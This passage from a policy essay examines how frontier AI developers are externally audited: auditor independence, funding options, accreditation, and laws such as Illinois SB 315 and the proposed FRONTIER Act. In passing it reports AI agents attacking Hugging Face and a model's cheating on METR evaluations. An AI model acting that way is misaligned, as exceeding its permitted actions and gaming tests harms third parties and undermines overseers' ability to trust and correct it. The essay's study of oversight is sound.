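A long cooling-off period could exclude many of the best candidates, because the most relevant experience comes from working at a frontier company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a recent employee of the audited company could instead work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question, under a lead auditor with no ties to the company. For example, a former OpenAI engineer might explain how the company's logs work but not help decide whether its monitoring is adequate.

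A company could abuse this exception by hiring a respectable lead auditor as a front while the subcontractor does all the actual auditing. One precaution is to have lead auditors personally sign their findings. Research cited by Brundage and colleagues suggests that this has improved results in financial auditing. A signature makes it harder for the signer to blame someone else afterwards, though it doesn't prove that the signer understood the work.

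Evaluators also need control of their own records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes could undermine their independence or the appearance of it. Evaluators who know that the developer will read every note may stop writing down suspicions, including correct ones. Having a neutral party hold the notes in escrow could protect the developer's secrets without giving the developer control of the notes.

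### Who pays now

Brundage and colleagues say that AI assessment organisations generally get their funding from a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier companies. Donors fund AVERI, and taxpayers fund the two government institutes.

Some of the most important support is in kind, such as the free API credits that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack used. Adan and colleagues consider a philanthropic grant to be under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but free credits only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. In the 12 African evaluation projects they examined, evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small, and those projects had far fewer resources than METR does. But any evaluator whose work would stop if a developer closed its account is dependent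 in the same way.

Philanthropic funding avoids this problem, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls it too unpredictable and too small to support a robust system. A donor can also lose interest or have strong views about AI risk. An evaluator that depends on one foundation has reason to worry about whether its findings will please that foundation.

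### Who could pay instead

In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues list alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor. They do not yet recommend any, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. The table adds an obvious weakness of each.

| Who would pay | Why this might help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they misjudge a risk | Policies have limits, so an insurer has little reason to study a disaster much larger than its cover |
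| A pool run by a regulator | A company can't stop the fee to punish a critical auditor | Officials could steer work towards auditors they like |
| Business customers in high-stakes sectors | They need to know whether the product is safe | Each would prefer that another customer paid, and people who aren't customers may bear the harm |
| A levy on the whole industry | The cost to each developer is small | An industry body could pick auditors who are gentle with everyone |

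A levy could raise enough money. If developers with combined annual revenue of $10 billion paid 0.1% of it, the fund would receive $10 million a year. That would pay for 16 to 33 audits at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, at the paper's estimated costs.

Tech Policy Press proposes an "AI Assessment Fund" into which frontier companies would pool money, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members. This would make auditors less dependent on the individual companies they audit. But the Forum is the developers' association, and its report on outside assessments recommends them "where appropriate", which developers currently decide for themselves. The developers might all prefer a fund that never produced embarrassing findings about any of them. The fund would be more credible if an independent board ran it and the companies could neither choose the board's members nor stop contributing.

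Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants governments as well as companies to pay into a pool for audits, and that Anthropic has also endorsed pooled payment. That is encouraging, but a pool changes little if each developer still picks its own auditor, because auditors would still compete for the developer's favour. In the Gujarat trial, plants no longer chose or paid their auditors.

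Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Under the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in autumn 2026, each company still chose its own evaluators.

### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

A customer can't easily tell a careful audit from a careless one, so someone has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work, which would let academics gain experience. Accreditation would show that an auditor is competent, but not that they did a particular audit properly.

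One proposal for supervising auditors is an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron scandal. The PCAOB sets standards for the auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. The AI version would be a non-profit that could pay more than the civil service, and a government would give final approval to its standards. It could fine auditors, withdraw their accreditation, and have a second team repeat an audit with the same access to see whether it reached the same conclusion.

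Regularly repeating a firm's audits deters leniency better than withdrawing its licence after a disaster. Suppose leniency earns an audit firm an extra $2 million a year, and losing its licence would cost it $50 million. If only a disaster would expose the leniency, and the chance of one is 20% over ten years, the firm expects to gain $20 million and lose $10 million over that period. If inspectors repeat its audits every year and have a 50% chance of noticing the leniency, the firm expects to gain $2 million and lose $25 million in the first year.

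The threat also has to be believable. Arthur Andersen's clients deserted it after Enron, but Scholl says that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its accountants paid a fine of just $745,000. AI auditing could also end up with only a few large firms, as product testing has, because size makes laboratories and accreditations cheaper to maintain. If only three firms could audit a frontier developer, a regulator would hesitate to close one.

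An oversight board can itself come under industry or government influence. Brundage and colleagues would give many of its seats to people from outside both AI and auditing, fund it from several sources, and let several governments appoint and remove members. This would make it harder for any one group to control the board, but could also make it slow to agree.

The PCAOB's record is a reason to expect only modest results from inspecting auditors, since regular inspection has exposed their failings without ending them. According to Brundage and colleagues, PCAOB inspections have repeatedly found auditors who tick boxes and neglect detail, more than two decades after Enron.

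Auditors may need protection as well as supervision. If a critical report lowered a developer's share price, the developer could sue the auditor, and most auditors are far smaller than their clients. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour a *safe harbour*, a legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised good practice. They warn that the developer or the auditor must still be liable when somebody gets hurt.

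### Whether the auditors should be private

Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do most of the auditing under government supervision. They argue that governments struggle to recruit and keep specialists, adapt slowly, and already hold so much power over AI that others should do the auditing.

The argument about expertise holds better in some countries than in others. The UK's AISI has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which makes it larger than METR. Its American counterpart is poorly funded and fits the paper's description much better. The evidence for the argument about speed is also mixed, since private evaluators have struggled to keep up with new models too.

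Spreading power is the best of the three reasons. The American institute lost directors and suddenly stopped publishing its findings, which shows how quickly a government can weaken a public evaluator. An independent private auditor could have continued to publish. But private auditing is also concentrated, with METR now examining both Anthropic and OpenAI, so spreading power would require many more private auditors.

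Leaving audits to governments would also give most of the influence to a few countries. Adan and colleagues studied three joint tests by an international network of government institutes and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, progressed from annotating data to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. A country that doesn't run the models would have to trust someone else's results, whether the auditor was public or private.

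Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, defends private auditing by licensed *independent verification organisations*. As Scholl describes Fathom's proposal, the government would set outcome-based safety standards and license private verifiers. Developers could then choose to have a verifier certify their systems in return for partial protection from lawsuits. Freedman argues that this would "insulate the facts" from political decisions about what to force companies to do.

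Scholl replies that facts don't protect anything from politics, since people fight about vaccines even though they are safe. This is true, but Freedman's proposal could be useful even if the fighting continued, because a minister would find it harder to rewrite an unwelcome result that a private verifier had already published. Kalkar and colleagues support a similar division of labour, in which verifiers apply criteria that lawmakers set rather than deciding for themselves which risks deserve regulation.

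Facts and policy are harder to separate than Freedman suggests. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. If a standard set the limit at 50 hours, the verifier's choice of method would decide whether the model passed. The government would have to specify the method as well as the limit, or the verifier would in effect be making policy.

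Scholl's main objection is that verifiers would compete on speed and cost. Developers would avoid a verifier that did more than the minimum, because it would charge more and take longer. Their customers might not object to a lenient verifier. Someone buying a building wants it to meet the fire code because a fire would destroy their own property, but much of the harm from an AI system may fall on people who never bought it. Some customers might even see a lenient verifier as a sign that the developer was concentrating on new features.

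This is a strong objection to any system in which developers choose among verifiers, and it also counts against the hope that customers will demand strict audits. Fathom's proposal would let the government withdraw a licence, but that penalty is slow, and it failed to discipline the rating agencies. Licensing alone also wouldn't settle how much access verifiers get. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* acknowledges that the access an evaluator gets shapes its whole method, so a verifier that asked for less access might win more clients.

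Scholl rejects random assignment as a remedy because verifiers that get work by lottery would have no reason to develop better tests. The Gujarat trial suggests that random assignment can still leave auditors a reason to improve. It combined random assignment with payment for accuracy, so auditors could earn more by doing better work but not by pleasing the plants they audited. An AI oversight board could do something similar by giving verifiers more chances in the lottery if their findings held up when a second team repeated the work. Verifiers would then compete for the board's approval instead of the developer's.

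The scheme would have to start with the parts of an audit that a second team can check, such as attacks on safeguards and comparisons of the tested model with the released one. Judgements about governance would need slower review by experienced people. The scheme would also need a rule that developers can't refuse the auditor they draw, except for a specific conflict such as recent work for a rival. Scholl's article doesn't say who should audit frontier developers if private verifiers don't. A government institute would face many of the same problems if it had to ask each developer for access.

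## What laws and agreements require of outside auditors

A law can give auditors access that a developer would otherwise refuse. Lawmakers also have to decide what auditors should judge, and they have proposed two different tasks. In a *compliance audit*, the auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. In an *adequacy assessment*, the auditor judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough.

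Suppose the imaginary company's framework promises only to test each new model's hacking ability before release and to give the chief executive the results. Testing shows that a new model can break into hospital networks unaided, and the chief executive reads the results but releases the model anyway. The company would pass a compliance audit because it kept both promises, but it would surely fail an adequacy assessment.

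### Keeping a promise or making a good one

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor for a compliance audit every year from 2028. Each developer must publish a framework on ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased weights, but it sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards itself. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and assesses its internal controls.

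The auditor has to check compliance with a whole section of the Illinois act, and that section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor therefore seems obliged to check at least some of the company's public safety claims.

Compliance audits are fairly predictable, because two auditors who read the same precise promise should usually reach the same conclusion. But these audits also give companies a reason to make vague promises. A company can fail its audit if it promises to stop any release that scores above 50% on a set of hacking exercises, but it can hardly fail if it only promises to "take the results into account." A company that expects to break one of its own rules may also be able to relax the rule first, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

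The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require both compliance audits and adequacy assessments. Developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development would count as "large" and need a compliance audit every year. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also need an adequacy assessment at least every six months. Because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, a company that spent $15 billion on a model for internal use and sold little would not need an adequacy assessment.

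The bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of each. If *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the chance of a catastrophe and *H* the harm it would do, one simple reading is that the company passes when

*B* > *p* × *H*.

Suppose a model has an expected benefit of $30 billion and could cause a catastrophe costing $2 trillion. If the chance of the catastrophe is 1%, the expected harm is $20 billion and the company passes the test. If the chance is 2%, the expected harm is $40 billion and the company fails. Two honest assessors could easily disagree by more than a factor of two about the probability of such a rare event, and few safety specialists know how to estimate a model's economic benefits.

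A company could also pass this test despite obvious negligence. In the 1% case, a $10 million filter that halved the risk would reduce expected harm by $10 billion, but the company would pass without it. Officials could fix this by requiring good practice in the minimum rules for frameworks, which the bill directs them to write. An adequacy assessment would still catch far more than a compliance audit, including the decision to release a model that can attack hospitals.

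### What applies in December 2026

No US law yet in effect requires a frontier developer to hire an outside auditor. The table compares the main instruments.

| Instrument and status | What the company is judged against | Access guaranteed | Who approves the auditor | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice: in use, voluntary to sign | Evaluators test models and do not judge the company | Free access to the riskiest models | No licensing body | The developer has to take it into account |
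| California SB 813 and AB 1405: signed, SB 813 in effect from January 2027 | State law or recognised standards | None, because audits are voluntary | The state | No new duty to be audited |
| Illinois SB 315: signed, audits from January 2028 | Its own framework and the act's disclosure rules | All materials reasonably necessary | Nobody | Publication, and possible fines for breaking its framework |
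| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit: bill | Its own framework | Materials, records, staff and systems | Nobody | Publication, and possible daily fines for breaking its framework |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment: bill | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems | A federal official | A published report and a required reply; a possible suspension if catastrophe is imminent |
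| White House accord: pledge | Whether controls work "as intended" | None | Nobody | A board committee has to see that the company fixes the problem |

Kahn notes that the EU AI Act does not explicitly call for audits of developers' own evaluations. But its Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the act, requires those whose models could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access to the models.

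The Code lets a developer release a model without outside evaluation if the model is at least about as safe as a suitable earlier model, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is realistic because the field is so small, but a company that offered evaluators poor terms might also find nobody willing.

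California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois used the same template as those two laws and added an audit requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent audit requirement in either of them. The Illinois version of the template also requires a company to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, though a company could apparently comply by disclosing that it used none.

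Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as a move away from relying solely on companies' own documents. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement takes effect a year later.

California approved two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it. These organisations will need expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

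These laws regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire them, so a developer could hire a verifier to impress customers or ignore the scheme. Governor Newsom's expert group, which was due to report in November, could recommend a stronger approach. Jefferson Public Radio reports that he asked the group whether California should require evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful systems. Such a requirement would probably need another law.

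### The bill that could replace the state laws

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Transformer called the draft the best and most serious AI safety bill yet, mainly because its auditors would judge adequacy. The draft would have had CAISI, the government testing institute, license the auditors and given it $100 million a year, ten times its current budget. The FRONTIER Act assigns licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead.

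The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which contains the rules for frontier developers, and the House sent it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined bill might be eligible for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In late November, Broadband Breakfast still described the bill as a proposal. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

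The bill would also prevent states from regulating the same subjects, including outside audits of frontier developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the bill is aimed at. Illinois could therefore lose its audit requirement before anyone has done an audit under it.

If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the first federal compliance audits would be due a year later, just before the Illinois audits were to start. Adequacy assessments would come later, because officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and companies would have up to a year after the first licence to hire a verifier. If officials used all 180 days and issued the first licence immediately afterwards, companies would have until about the middle of 2028. The requirement would not begin until a licensed verifier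 had capacity to take on a client, so slow licensing could delay it indefinitely.

Some supporters of the draft accepted the loss of state powers in exchange for a federal system. According to Transformer, Anton Leicht argued that passing the draft would start building federal expertise the country urgently needs. Critics worried that only Congress could then tighten the rules, and Congress has so far passed very little on frontier safety. The trade looks much better for adequacy assessments than for compliance audits, which Illinois has already required.

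### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed in September 2026 is a pledge. thezvi reproduces the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls over what its models can do and how they behave;
- an internal team that checks the controls;
- an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they are "operating as intended";
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

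The company decides what it intends, so this is closer to a compliance audit than to an adequacy assessment. Nobody outside has to see the results, and the text gives the auditor no right to particular records. When asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding, yeah."

thezvi expects companies to follow the accord because it asks for so little and because refusing would be hard to defend in public. He points out that the board committee may not help much, since OpenAI already had one before its agents attacked Hugging Face. In his view, the committee either didn't hear about the problems or failed to act.

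The six signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not visibly sign. The pledge could still lead to law, since the signatories wrote that it may make sense to codify its steps over time. Nearly 30 countries have also backed a joint call for independent AI evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

### Access and approval

The Illinois act guarantees auditors all the "materials" they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. It doesn't mention interviews or access to the company's systems. An auditor could argue that checking compliance requires both, but a company could argue that documents are enough. The FRONTIER Act avoids this dispute by listing records, personnel and systems for both kinds of audit.

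Companies could impose security rules under either text, such as making auditors read documents on site. For adequacy assessments, the federal bill requires these rules to be reasonable and narrowly tailored. The verifier also has to report any material limit on its access. A company that refused required access could be fined up to $1 million a day, but the fine requires a lawsuit, which would take too long for an auditor whose report is due in a week. Neither text provides the fast, independent mediation that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

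In Illinois, the company chooses its own auditor, who must be competent. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't link the auditor's fee to the findings. No state body checks the auditor's qualifications in advance. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which don't yet exist for much of AI safety. California's register and verification scheme could help an Illinois company find a suitable firm, though Illinois doesn't require it to use them.

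Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would have to choose a licensed verifier. To get a licence, a verifier would have to submit its methods for approval and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem, recommended adequate fixes and been ignored.

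This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, which matters because developers would still choose among them. It might also encourage long lists of recommendations, written mainly to protect the licence. A better safeguard against lenient verifiers is the Under Secretary's power under the bill to order another assessment at any time to reproduce the findings. Regular checks of this kind would resemble the second measurements that helped make pollution audits in Gujarat honest.

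Licensed verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. This would protect a small non-profit from ruin if it made an honest mistake. But it would leave a careless verifier with little to fear except losing its licence, which makes the official checks more important.

### Whether a bad finding changes anything

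Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Broadband Breakfast reports that she cited the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation.

The FRONTIER Act sets deadlines for handling a verifier's report. Suppose a verifier reports that a company can't properly monitor its internal AI agents, and recommends that none run unattended until it can. The company has 14 days to describe what it will do, and replies that it will consider the matter next year. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on that reply, and calls it inadequate. By the thirtieth day, the company must publish the original report, with redactions, and send the government a summary that includes the verifier's opinion.

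The company has now met every deadline. It could be fined for skipping one of these steps or misrepresenting its plans, but the bill lists no penalty for ignoring the recommendation itself. Officials would have to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", and those rules might cover this case. But that phrase appears among the rules for licensing verifiers, so it may refer to corrections by verifiers, not developers.

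In June, an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the bill would require companies to do exactly what verifiers considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. The version introduced in July doesn't clearly require this.

The government would have much more power in an emergency. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend development or use of a model, including inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day. This leaves a gap for problems between a minor fault and an imminent catastrophe, which a company would usually have the most time to fix.

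Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, replies to Bogen that it holds companies and verifiers to one public standard, and that the government can revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proves unreliable. This deals with bad verifiers but doesn't answer Bogen's question about what happens when a good one finds a problem. Fathom largely concedes her point by asking for more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

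The other answer, from the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is that strong legal requirements discourage testing for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT replies in the same Jefferson Public Radio article that organisations tend to do only the minimum when they test to meet a legal requirement, which can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Both are probably right. A legal minimum would do most for companies that currently allow little testing, and it might do little for those that already invite more than the law would require.

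Publishing the report would also put some pressure on the company, even without a penalty. A hospital could cancel its contract after reading the report, and an injured person's lawyer could ask why the company had ignored the warning. This pressure works badly when the people at risk aren't customers or when the important passage is redacted.

Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for first violating its own framework and up to $3 million for each later violation. For a company at the revenue threshold, the first fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The state can't use the audit provision to punish a company for having a weak framework, as long as the company follows it.

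If companies had to obey every recommendation, a private verifier would be giving orders with the force of law, and a mistaken order could be very expensive. A better arrangement would let the Under Secretary review a recommendation and order the company to carry it out, subject to a quick appeal. The verifier would still supply the evidence, but a public official would be responsible for the decision.

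### Capture and "regulatory moats"

The paper Bogen co-wrote also warns of *capture*, where companies gain control over how they are scrutinized, and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies by making it too expensive for others to compete. These warnings are worth considering because large developers support outside assessment. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act and that Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas.

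The audit thresholds address fairly well the concern that audit requirements would protect established developers from competition. A new company with $40 million in revenue over three years would need no audit, and only the biggest companies would need the adequacy assessments. Illinois likewise exempts companies with no more than $500 million in annual revenue. Although both sets of thresholds would exempt some dangerous models, neither would make a small start-up pay for an audit.

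Barriers to entry that protect existing verifiers seem more likely. To win approval under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant would have to submit detailed methods and show that it has qualified staff. This would add to the advantages of large audit firms and work against the competitive market that Fathom hopes for. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report each year on barriers to entry and threats to verifiers' independence. Those reports might reveal capture early, but Congress would still have to act on them.

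Saxena quotes Representative Sam Liccardo listing outside auditing among the ideas that both large developers and safety advocates support. That agreement may last only while the details are vague. The two groups are likely to disagree about who chooses the auditor and whether a company must act on the auditor's findings. Those details will largely determine whether the moats and capture that Bogen and her co-authors describe occur.

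### The closest match to the definition

The adequacy assessment in the FRONTIER Act comes closest to what Brundage and colleagues call a frontier AI audit. A licensed outside verifier would have confidential access and would judge the company's practices against an external standard. The assessment would also cover internal use, which testing tied to a release can miss. If new information overturned a favourable finding, the verifier would have to report this within seven days. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when the conditions they depend on no longer hold.

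The assessment is weaker at verifying a company's claims. The verifier would report whether the company follows its framework and would have to correct some statements the company had made to the government. But the bill does not explicitly require the verifier to check the system card a customer relies on. The bill also covers only catastrophic risks, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Most fraud and emotional harm would be outside its scope.

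SB 315 is the closest of the enacted laws. It requires outside auditors, access to confidential material and at least some checking of claims, but it mainly holds the company to the company's own framework. It also has the same narrow focus on catastrophes. The EU Code gives evaluators useful access to models but doesn't require them to examine how the whole company behaves. California's two laws could improve the supply of competent auditors but don't require developers to hire them. The White House accord already applies to some of the most important developers, but it doesn't define how deep the audit must go or require anyone to publish the result.
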